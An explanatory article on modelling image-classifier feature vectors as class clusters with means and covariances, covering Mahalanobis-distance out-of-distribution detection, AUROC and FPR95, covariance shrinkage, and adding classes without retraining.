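# Class clusters in the feature space of image classifiers: fitting them, reading them and using them to detect off-distribution inputs

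## How an image classifier represents its classes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. Just before its final decision, the network converts the picture into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the feature vector. The vectors of pictures from one class tend to gather in one region of the space of all such vectors. Researchers describe each region by its mean, which gives its centre, and its covariance, which gives its spread in each direction. They use this description to examine what the network has learned about its classes and to flag inputs unlike the training data.

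### From pixels to probabilities

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network trained on it receives each photograph, such as one of a cat, as 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. The early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, and the last convolutional layer produces a grid of responses for each filter. The network averages each grid to a single number, and the list of these averages is the feature vector $z$.

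The feature vector's length depends on the network's design. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) gives a length of 512 for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and 2,048 for the larger ResNet-50. Two transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them, have vectors of length 768 (ViT-B/16) and 1,024 (Swin-B).

The final layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes a score (a "logit") for each:

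$$s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all classes. If there were only three classes and the cat photograph scored 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The network would predict "cat", and the largest probability, 67%, would be its softmax confidence.

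### Why the penultimate layer

The feature vector $z$ is the output of the penultimate layer. The final layer computes a linear score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax preserves the order of these scores. The network ranks cat above dog when $(w_{cat} - w_{dog}) \cdot z + (b_{cat} - b_{dog})$ is positive, so the boundary between the two classes is flat in feature space. If the network classifies well, its earlier layers must already have mapped images of different classes to regions that flat boundaries can separate. This makes the penultimate layer the natural place to look for an orderly arrangement of classes.

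The feature vector also contains more information than the scores. Ten scores can depend on at most ten directions in a 512-dimensional space, so a change along any of the other 502 or more leaves every score unchanged. Yang and colleagues split each vector into the part along the predicted class's weight vector and the remainder, and found that the remainders of one class tend to share a direction of their own. The remainder can still alter the scores of the other classes, so their description of it as what the classifier discards is slightly too strong.

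Class clusters also appear in earlier layers. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) computes crude summaries of a convolutional layer in a CIFAR-10 network, such as each filter's largest response. These summaries form compact groups that match the class labels. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual reliance on the penultimate layer wastes information, so they combine features from several blocks of layers.

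### Class clusters

The network turns each cat picture into a feature vector, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The points for all available cat pictures form a cloud. This cloud is a sample from the distribution of features given the class "cat", which gives the probability that the vector of a randomly drawn cat picture lands in any particular region. The mean is the average cat vector, at the centre of the cloud. The covariance describes how far the cloud extends in each direction and which features rise and fall together. A cigar-shaped cloud and a ball-shaped one can have the same mean but differ in covariance. The class cluster is the set of feature vectors of all images of a class, summarised by the mean and covariance, which in practice are estimated from a sample of training pictures.

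*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) contains a well-known picture of such clusters. It shows the final features of a 34-layer ResNet for the CIFAR-10 test images, drawn on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close. The ten classes appear as separate clusters. The picture is good evidence that the classes occupy different regions of the feature space, but poor evidence about the shape of each cluster, because t-SNE distorts distances and shapes.

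### Three claims about the clusters

People who use this model of a classifier tend to rely on some mixture of three claims:

1. A mean and a covariance describe the features of a class well.
2. The clusters reflect meaning: pictures in one region show the same kind of thing, and classes that people consider similar lie near each other.
3. An input whose features lie far from all the clusters is unfamiliar to the network.

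Lee and colleagues combined the claims about description and distance. They assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution fully determined by its mean and covariance, and they scored a new input by its distance to the nearest class. Their success is not necessarily evidence for every claim, because each can hold without the others.

A good description need not give good detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, fitted Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They then spoiled the fit on purpose, blending the covariance step by step towards one with equal spread in every direction. The worse the Gaussians described the training classes, the better they detected foreign pictures. (The same authors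 go further and argue that features learned only to tell known classes apart cannot settle whether an input is foreign.)

Class clusters can be arranged in a way that makes sense to people and still be poor at detecting off-distribution inputs. ImageNet has a class for bagels but none for donuts. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested a vision transformer with a detector based on cluster distance, set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The detector also accepted 84% of the donut pictures, because the network confused donuts with bagels, which most people would also consider similar.

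If a "dog" class were half close-up faces and half distant dogs on grass, its features might form two clouds, each meaningful, with the class mean in the empty space between them. A network that had memorised randomly assigned labels could have compact clusters that match nothing a person would recognise.

How often the claims all hold depends on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) applied the same kind of distance score to many pretrained vision models and found that it worked on some and failed on others. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the score worked, and detection was often no better on models that were more than ten percentage points more accurate than others.

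### Inputs from outside the training distribution

An off-distribution input, called "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in the literature, is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish semantic shift, where the image shows an object that fits no training class, from covariate shift, where the class is known but conditions such as the style of the image have changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes. For a classifier trained on daytime images with no bicycle class, a bicycle by day is a semantic shift, a familiar object at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

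Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the application. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still label it "dog". In medical imaging, a hospital may prefer a model that rejects any image unlike its training images. In most published work, "out-of-distribution" refers to new classes.

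Researchers also distinguish near off-distribution inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, from far ones, which do not, but they draw the line in different places. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), called a test set near if only its classes were new, and far if the images also looked obviously different. Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets for CIFAR-10 by image content, but those for ImageNet by how difficult they are for existing detectors, so the finding that near inputs are harder to detect on their ImageNet benchmark follows from how they defined "near".

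For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is a standard near case. It has the same number of pictures, taken from the same larger collection but spread over 100 other classes. SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, is a standard far case. For ImageNet classifiers, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and inspected every picture to make sure that it shows no object from an ImageNet class. In a sample of 400 pictures from Places, a scene collection then commonly used as off-distribution data, 59.5% of the clear cases contained such an object, so a detector was penalized for correctly accepting them.

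### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each input a score, which here is higher for more normal inputs, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random off-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of off-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

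Suppose 20 in-distribution pictures get the scores 2, 6 and eighteen values of 10 or more, while five off-distribution pictures get 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The in-distribution picture has the higher score in 20 + 19 + 19 + 18 + 18 = 94 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. To accept 95% of the in-distribution pictures, 19 out of 20, the threshold must be 6. The off-distribution pictures with scores 8 and 9 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

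If the one in-distribution score of 6 were 10 instead, the AUROC would rise only from 0.94 to 0.96, but the threshold could rise to 10 and FPR95 would drop to zero. FPR95 depends heavily on the few least typical in-distribution inputs, so papers usually report both metrics.

Zhang and colleagues treat off-distribution inputs as the "positive" ones, so their similarly named measure is the share of normal inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of off-distribution inputs. In the original example, the detector would have to catch all five off-distribution pictures and would also reject the normal pictures with scores 2 and 6, which gives 10% instead of 40%. Neither measure accounts for how common off-distribution inputs are. If one input in a thousand is off-distribution, a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises about fifty false alarms for every off-distribution input it receives.

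### Why softmax confidence is a poor alarm

The detector that takes the least compute flags an input when the softmax confidence is low, without using clusters. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this as the baseline for other methods to beat.

Softmax confidence can be high even for an input that belongs to none of the known classes, because softmax divides 100% among those classes and depends only on the differences between their scores. The cat photograph had scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gave a confidence of 67%. If the constants $b_c$ are zero, an input whose feature vector points the same way but is five times as long has scores of 10, 5 and 0. Its confidence is over 99%, although its vector may lie far outside every cluster.

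Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for whole networks. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so a network built from them is linear within each of a finite number of regions. When an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays inside a single region, where the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to the factor and the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region.

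Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. The construction was therefore tried on random noise, which was scaled up until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident and then clipped to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. The problem also occurs with ordinary images. The same network's average confidence was 95% on the CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on the house numbers of SVHN, and its FPR95 for SVHN was 78%.

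Low confidence can also mislead, because a picture of a familiar class may be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores could barely separate these photographs from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of around 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 of such scores was above 60%.

Softmax confidence can rank inputs quite well even when it is far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored even higher, and the AUROC for separating digits from noise was 90%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects earlier results, including three AUROCs between 89.9% and 91.8% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Softmax confidence can also outperform cluster distance. On the near test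 sets for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 76.0% for softmax confidence with a ResNet-50, and 55.4% for the cluster distance of Lee and colleagues.

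## Fitting a mean and a covariance to each class

Fitting the cluster model requires a trained network and one pass of its labelled training images through it. The network's weights don't change, so the method also works on a classifier that somebody else trained. The method has barely changed since Lee and colleagues published it in 2018. *MahaVar* (2026), a detector, still starts from one mean per class and one covariance shared by all classes.

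### From training images to a mean and a covariance

The steps are:

1. Run every training image $i$ through the frozen network and store its feature vector $z_i$.
2. Sort the vectors by the true label $y_i$ of the image.
3. Average the vectors of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\hat\mu_c$.
4. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute the tied covariance $\hat\Sigma$ from these deviations.
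5. Invert $\hat\Sigma$.

Step 2 sorts the images by true label because the network misclassifies some of them. Sorting by predicted label would cut every cluster off at the decision boundary and make the classes look better separated than they are.

If class $c$ has $N_c$ training images and all classes together have $N$, the formulas are

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i \qquad\qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

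Each product in the second formula is a square table. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the image's deviation in feature $j$ times its deviation in feature $k$. In the average of these tables, the diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features rise and fall together.

Take a toy network with only two features and twelve training pictures:

| Class | Feature vectors | Mean |
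| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) | (2, 0) |
| dog | (−1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5), (−3, 0.5), (−3, −0.5) | (−2, 0) |
| truck | (1, 5.5), (1, 4.5), (−1, 5.5), (−1, 4.5) | (0, 5) |

Every vector differs from its class mean by 1 in the first feature and by 0.5 in the second, so the variances are 1 and 0.25. The products of the two deviations are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero. The tied covariance is therefore diag(1, 0.25), and its inverse is diag(1, 4).

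Step 4 subtracts the class mean rather than the mean of all twelve vectors so that it measures only the spread within a class. The variances around the overall mean, (0, 1.67), are 3.67 and 5.81, and most of that comes from the gaps between the classes.

Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that the tied covariance is also an average of the separate class covariances, weighted by each class's share of the images. A class with ten times as many images as another therefore has ten times the weight in the tied covariance.

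These formulas require no assumption about the distribution. If the classes are Gaussian, the formulas also give the maximum-likelihood fit, under which the observed vectors are most probable. Lecture slides from NYU state this for a single Gaussian and note that using one covariance for all classes gives Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method. Some statisticians would divide by $N$ minus the number of classes instead of $N$, to correct for having estimated the means. For CIFAR-10, that changes the covariance by 0.02%.

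### The Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector $z$ to the mean of class $c$ is

$$D_c^2(z) = (z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\hat\mu_c)$$

With a diagonal covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared differences in each feature, each divided by that feature's variance. The cat and dog means differ by 4 in the first feature and by 0 in the second, so their squared distance is $16/1 + 0/0.25 = 16$. The cat and truck means differ by 2 and 5, so their squared distance is $4/1 + 25/0.25 = 104$. The ordinary squared distances are 16 and 29. The truck mean is so much further from the cat mean because they differ by 5 in the second feature, which hardly varies among pictures of one class.

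Real features are correlated, so dividing feature by feature is not enough. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of the covariance are perpendicular directions along which the deviations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along $v_j$. In these terms,

$$D_c^2(z) = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_j\cdot(z-\hat\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, describe the same calculation as whitening. They rotate the space onto the eigenvectors, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and measure ordinary distance in the result. In the toy example the eigenvectors are the two axes, and whitening doubles the second coordinate. The truck mean moves to (0, 10), and its squared distance to the cat mean is $2^2 + 10^2 = 104$, as before.

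Dividing by $\lambda_j$ is also the method's weak point, because a direction with a variance of 0.0001 has its squared deviations multiplied by 10,000. Bolluyt and Comaniciu argue that a large pretrained model leaves many directions almost unused when applied to one dataset, and that the distance then magnifies any noise in them.

A distance is hard to interpret without knowing the number of features. If the covariance is invertible, the average squared distance from the training vectors to their own class means is exactly the number of features, whatever the shape of the clusters. This average is 2 in the toy example and 2,048 with the features of a ResNet-50. A picture with a squared distance of 104 to its class mean would be an extreme outlier in the toy example but unusually close to the mean with the ResNet-50 features.

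(Some papers take the square root, among them Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*. This leaves the order of the distances unchanged.)

### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Gaussian classes with a tied covariance lead to a softmax of linear scores, just like the network's final layer. This is the main theoretical argument for the model. Under the Gaussian assumption, the density of class $c$ at $z$ is

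$$p(z\mid c) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of class $c$ among all images. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once $z$ is known:

$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{\pi_c\,p(z\mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(z\mid k)}$$

Multiplying out the exponent splits it into three terms:

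$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The term $-\frac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ does not depend on the class, and neither does the factor in front of the exponential. Both appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel. What remains is

$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c\cdot z+b_c)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k\cdot z+b_k)},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$$

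This is a softmax with linear scores. In the toy example the three classes are equally common, so $\log\pi_c$ is the same for each and cancels. The weights are (2, 0) for cat, (−2, 0) for dog and (0, 20) for truck, and the constants are −2, −2 and −50. A picture at (1, 0) scores 0 for cat, −4 for dog and −50 for truck, so the softmax gives cat a probability of 98%.

The distances give the same answer. The picture's squared distance is 1 to the cat mean and 9 to the dog mean, and half the difference is 4, the gap between the two scores. When the classes are equally common, the class with the highest score is always the one with the nearest cluster. When some classes are more common than others, the rule in the lecture notes of Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) is to subtract $\log\pi_c$ from half the squared distance and choose the class with the smallest result. A class nine times as common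 as another is then chosen over it even if its squared distance is larger, as long as the difference is less than $2\log 9$, or about 4.4.

The cancellation depends on the tied covariance. If each class has its own $\Sigma_c$, the term $-\frac12 z^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}z$ differs between classes, so it stays in the formula. The scores are then quadratic in $z$ and the boundaries are curved, so the linear final layer of an ordinary classifier cannot reproduce them.

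### Why a softmax does not imply Gaussian classes

It is tempting to run the argument backwards: the network ends in a softmax, so its features must be Gaussian with a tied covariance. This doesn't follow. Take any non-negative function $h(z)$ and let the density of each class be

$$p(z\mid c) = \frac{h(z)\exp(w_c\cdot z)}{Z_c},\qquad Z_c=\int h(z)\exp(w_c\cdot z)\,dz$$

where $Z_c$ must be finite and makes the density integrate to 1. In Bayes' rule $h(z)$ cancels, just as the quadratic term did, and the result is a softmax with weights $w_c$ and constants $b_c=\log\pi_c-\log Z_c$. The Gaussian case is the one where $h(z)=\exp(-\frac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z)$. A different $h$ could have long tails, or separate humps that give a class several clumps, and the softmax would be just as exact.

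For example, suppose a single feature is never negative, like the averaged outputs of ReLU units, and follows an exponential distribution in each class, with a mean of 1 for cats and 4 for dogs. The densities are $e^{-z}$ and $\frac14e^{-z/4}$, which are highest at zero and fall steadily. If the classes are equally common, the log odds of dog over cat are $0.75z-\log4$. This is linear in $z$, so a softmax gives exactly the right probabilities. But neither class is bell-shaped, and their variances are 1 and 16, so they don't share a covariance.

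*A Theoretical Analysis of Logistic Regression and Bayesian Classifiers* (2021) traces the link between such families of densities and logistic regression (the softmax for two classes) to Efron in 1975. In *Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation*, Matsuda and Hyvärinen (2018) found that a softmax classifier fixes the ratio between the densities of any two classes but leaves $h$ "totally unknown". This result assumes that the network's probabilities are correct, which is only approximately true of a trained network.

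Lee and colleagues conclude only that the features of a softmax classifier "might" also follow Gaussians. In their introduction they are less cautious, and give the equivalence with the softmax as their reason for assuming a good fit.

They also ran an empirical check in which they discarded the final layer of a 34-layer ResNet and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This matched the softmax's accuracy of 93.7% on CIFAR-10, 78.3% on CIFAR-100 and 96.7% on SVHN. Training does not force the final layer's weights to equal $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$, so the match suggests that the means and the tied covariance preserve nearly everything the network needs to tell its classes apart.

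Lee and colleagues took the match as support for the Gaussian assumption, but the support is weak, because fitting Gaussians to classes that aren't Gaussian often lowers accuracy very little. In the exponential example, the best boundary is at $z=1.85$ and classifies 73.6% of pictures correctly. Fitting Gaussians with a common variance puts the boundary halfway between the means, at $z=2.5$, and still classifies 72.7% correctly.

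Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, found the same in simulations with two classes and four non-Gaussian distributions. Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes Gaussians with a tied covariance, came within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier that used the correct distribution, but its probabilities were less accurate. On exponential data, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 5.8 percentage points, against 2.4 for the correct model. Logistic regression had a gap of 2.5 points there, as expected if a softmax can give the right probabilities even when the classes are not Gaussian.

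### One covariance or one per class

A tied covariance assumes that all clusters have the same shape and orientation, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Suppose the variance of the first toy feature were 1.5 for cats, 0.5 for dogs and still 1 for trucks. The average variance would still be 1, so a cat at (4, 0) and a dog at (−4, 0) would both have a squared distance of 4 to their own class means. If we used each class's own variance instead, the squared distances would be 2.7 for the cat and 8 for the dog, making the dog much more unusual for its class.

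Researchers accept this error because a covariance matrix has so many entries to estimate. For 2,048 features it has $2048\times2049/2 = 2{,}098{,}176$ distinct entries, and an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images. The deviations of 1,300 vectors from their mean span at most 1,299 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 749 or more, so the matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. The tied covariance has the same number of entries but is estimated from about 1.2 million images.

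Smaller datasets can have the same problem. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, slightly too few for an invertible covariance over the 512 features of a ResNet-18. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, so separate covariances are invertible, but they may still be inaccurate. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) notes that the estimate is well behaved only when there are far more samples than dimensions. With fewer samples, the smallest eigenvalues tend to be underestimated, which inflates the distance because it divides by them.

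Experiments comparing the two options disagree, and the amount of data explains only part of the disagreement. Kaymak and colleagues used a frozen vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and fitted half of the classes with at most 50 images each. Giving each of these classes its own covariance reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 82.9%. They suspect 50 images were too few.

Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FeCAM*, got the opposite result. They trained a ResNet-18 on half the classes of a dataset, froze it, and added the other classes in five batches. The accuracies, averaged over the stages, were:

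| Dataset | Means only | Tied covariance | Separate covariances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 68.8% | 70.9% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 54.1% | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-Subset (100 classes) | 72.2% | 75.8% | 78.3% |

Part of the covariance versions' advantage over the means alone comes from first taking the square root of every feature, which makes skewed distributions more symmetrical. This step alone raises the means-only figure for CIFAR-100 to 66.6%.

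Without corrections, the separate covariances reached only 29.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, less than half of what the means achieved alone. One cause is the shortage of images. Another is that distances to classes with different covariances are not comparable, since a widely spread class is "near" almost everything. The exact Gaussian rule compensates by adding the logarithm of the determinant of $\Sigma_c$ to the squared distance. Goswami and colleagues omit this term, so their rule is not quite the optimal Bayes classifier they call it. Instead, they rescale each covariance so that every feature has variance 1, which raised accuracy from 62.8% to 70.9% with the other corrections in place.

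Their setting also favours separate covariances. Half of the classes were new to the network, and their features were more spread out and more varied in shape than those of the trained classes. For the trained classes, ordinary distance to the mean already worked very well. Separate covariances therefore help less when the model covers only trained classes, as it usually does in a detector.

*Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) compared the options on networks that encode proteins. A full tied covariance was best for all five networks on one dataset, but separate covariances were best for four of the five on another. Choosing among the options probably requires testing them on held-out data.

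### Repairing a covariance that has no reliable inverse

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a perfectly round one:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\bar\lambda\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, and every eigenvalue moves towards the average. An eigenvalue of zero becomes $\rho\bar\lambda$, so the matrix has an inverse for any $\rho$ above zero. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* sets $\rho$ with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf, which minimises the expected squared error of the covariance estimate.

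Shrinkage also distorts the accurate parts of the estimated shape. With $\rho=0.2$, the toy variances of 1 and 0.25 become 0.925 and 0.325. The squared distance from cat to truck falls from 104 to 81, while that from cat to dog rises from 16 to 17. The value of $\rho$ that gives the most accurate covariance may not give the best classifier or detector.

Goswami and colleagues used a variant that adds multiples of the average variance and the average covariance to each class's covariance matrix. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy with separate covariances from 29.7% to 59.3%. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Subset, from 45.1% to 56.9%, even though each class there has 1,300 images for 512 features. For classes with five images, they made the added terms a hundred times larger, which leaves very little of the estimated shape. *Calibrating Higher-Order Statistics for Few-Shot Class-Incremental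 Learning with Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2024) also calls covariances from five images very poor, and adjusts the mean and covariance of each new class before shrinking.

Another option is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the eigenvalues above zero and gives the other directions no weight. This requires no tuning, but differences in directions in which the training images did not vary then have no effect on the distance. If the toy network had a third feature that was 0 for all twelve pictures, a new picture at (2, 0, 7) would have a distance of zero to the cat mean, even though no training picture had a third feature anywhere near 7. The pseudo-inverse also inverts the eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero, and these distort the distance the most.

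Dimension reduction also drops those, because it keeps only the directions with the largest variance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu keep enough eigenvectors of the tied covariance to account for 99% of the variance within classes, or 95% if the variance falls slowly from one eigenvector to the next. In tests on three pretrained image models and four datasets, each with a near and a far group of off-distribution images, this gave a higher AUROC than the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

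Dropping the directions with little variance within classes may discard the ones that separate the classes. In the toy example, the first feature has 80% of the variance within classes. Keeping only that feature would leave the distance from cat to dog at 16 but cut the distance from cat to truck from 104 to 4. Choosing directions by total variance, as ordinary principal component analysis does, would keep only the second feature and make cats and dogs indistinguishable.

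### Other ways to summarise a class

The simplest alternative is to store only the class means and use ordinary distance, which avoids inverting a matrix. This can classify very well when the network was trained on the classes in question, but it does less well when the network wasn't. Bolluyt and Comaniciu applied both distances to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC for the near test sets was 0.76 with ordinary distance and 0.91 with Mahalanobis distance.

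A compromise is to keep the variance of each feature and ignore the correlations. This takes 2,048 numbers instead of two million, and no variance is zero unless a feature never changes. Goswami and colleagues got 66.9% on CIFAR-100 with these diagonal covariances, compared with 64.8% using only the means and 70.9% using their full method.

If a class forms several clumps, we can model its density as a weighted sum of Gaussians, with a separate mean for each clump. This requires choosing the number of clumps. Each clump also has fewer images than the whole class, so the shortage of data gets worse unless the clumps share a covariance. Müller and Hein report that such mixtures have worked on small datasets with specially trained networks, but that nobody has yet made them work as an add-on to ordinary networks at the scale of ImageNet.

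Another method is to store every training vector, instead of means and covariances, and measure the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. This works for clusters of any shape, but for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 it requires storing about 10 gigabytes of vectors and searching them for each new input. A thousand means and a tied covariance take about 17 megabytes.

Nearest neighbours can also become less informative in spaces of many dimensions. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give the example of 50,000 points scattered evenly over a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of 0.9958 to contain ten of them on average, so a point's "neighbourhood" spans nearly the full width of the space in every dimension. Real features are not scattered evenly, and the problem is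 milder in practice. In the paper's tests with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, plain nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 47%, compared with 57% for Mahalanobis distance.

### Adding a class without retraining

Because the model consists of means and a covariance, it can take in a new class without any change to the network. Lee and colleagues run the new images through the network, compute their mean and their covariance $\hat\Sigma_{C+1}$, and update the tied covariance of the $C$ existing classes:

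$$\hat\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\,\hat\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\,\hat\Sigma_{C+1}$$

This weights all classes equally, so it agrees with the original formula only if they have the same number of images.

The update also changes the distances between the old classes. Suppose we add a frog class with covariance diag(1, 1.25) to the toy example. The variance of the second feature in the tied covariance doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, so the squared distance from cat to truck falls from 104 to 54, even though the cat and truck features are unchanged. A detector with a fixed threshold would need a new threshold.

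Lee and colleagues tested the procedure on a ResNet trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other classes one at a time. They compared it with ordinary distance to the means and with a softmax layer retrained on the new images and a small store of old ones. They scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. Mahalanobis distance scored 40.0%, ordinary distance 32.9% and the softmax layer 32.7%. When the network was trained on all of CIFAR-100 and the new classes were 100 from ImageNet, the scores were 22.1%, 17.1% and 15.6%. These low scores suggest that the features of a network trained on a few dozen classes do not separate new classes very well.

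Kaymak and colleagues simplify the procedure by never updating the covariance. A new class needs only a mean, which they update after each labelled image. If the mean of $n$ images is $\mu$, the next vector $z$ changes it to $(n\mu+z)/(n+1)$. The distances between old classes stay fixed, and a class can start from a single image. The drawback is that the new class's covariance is estimated from other classes.

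In their experiments, adding classes this way lowered accuracy only slightly. Their frozen transformer, DINOv2, had learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures. Accuracy was 85.3% with half of the CIFAR-100 classes added this way, against 85.7% with all 100 fitted at once. Retraining the whole network on the same images gave 89.7%, so most of the gap from retraining came from freezing the features. With a smaller transformer, whose training data contained no classes similar to the test classes, the method reached 62.6% and retraining 72.4%.

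## What good test accuracy proves about class separation

A classifier that labels new pictures correctly must put most pictures of different classes in different parts of feature space, which has a short proof. High accuracy doesn't imply that the classes form tight, well-spaced groups, although people who fit clusters often take it as evidence that they do. Counterexamples with a single feature are enough to show this.

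### From error rates to overlap

The final layer divides feature space into one region per class. Let $R_i$ be the region where class $i$ has the highest score, and let $e_i$ be the fraction of class $i$ images that the classifier gets wrong.

1. The prediction depends only on the feature vector, so a picture of class $i$ gets the right label exactly when its vector lies in $R_i$. This region therefore holds $1-e_i$ of class $i$.
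2. A picture of class $j$ whose vector lies in $R_i$ gets the wrong label. The region therefore holds at most $e_j$ of class $j$, and less if some of the errors go to other classes.
3. The shares of the two classes in $R_i$ therefore differ by at least $1-e_i-e_j$.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference of this kind that any region $A$ can produce:

$$TV(P_i,P_j)=\sup_A\,\big|P_i(A)-P_j(A)\big|$$

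It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. Since $R_i$ is one of the possible regions,

$$TV(P_i,P_j)\;\ge\;1-e_i-e_j$$

With 5% errors in each class, the total variation distance between the two class densities is at least 0.90. The area under both curves is one minus this distance, so it is at most 10%.

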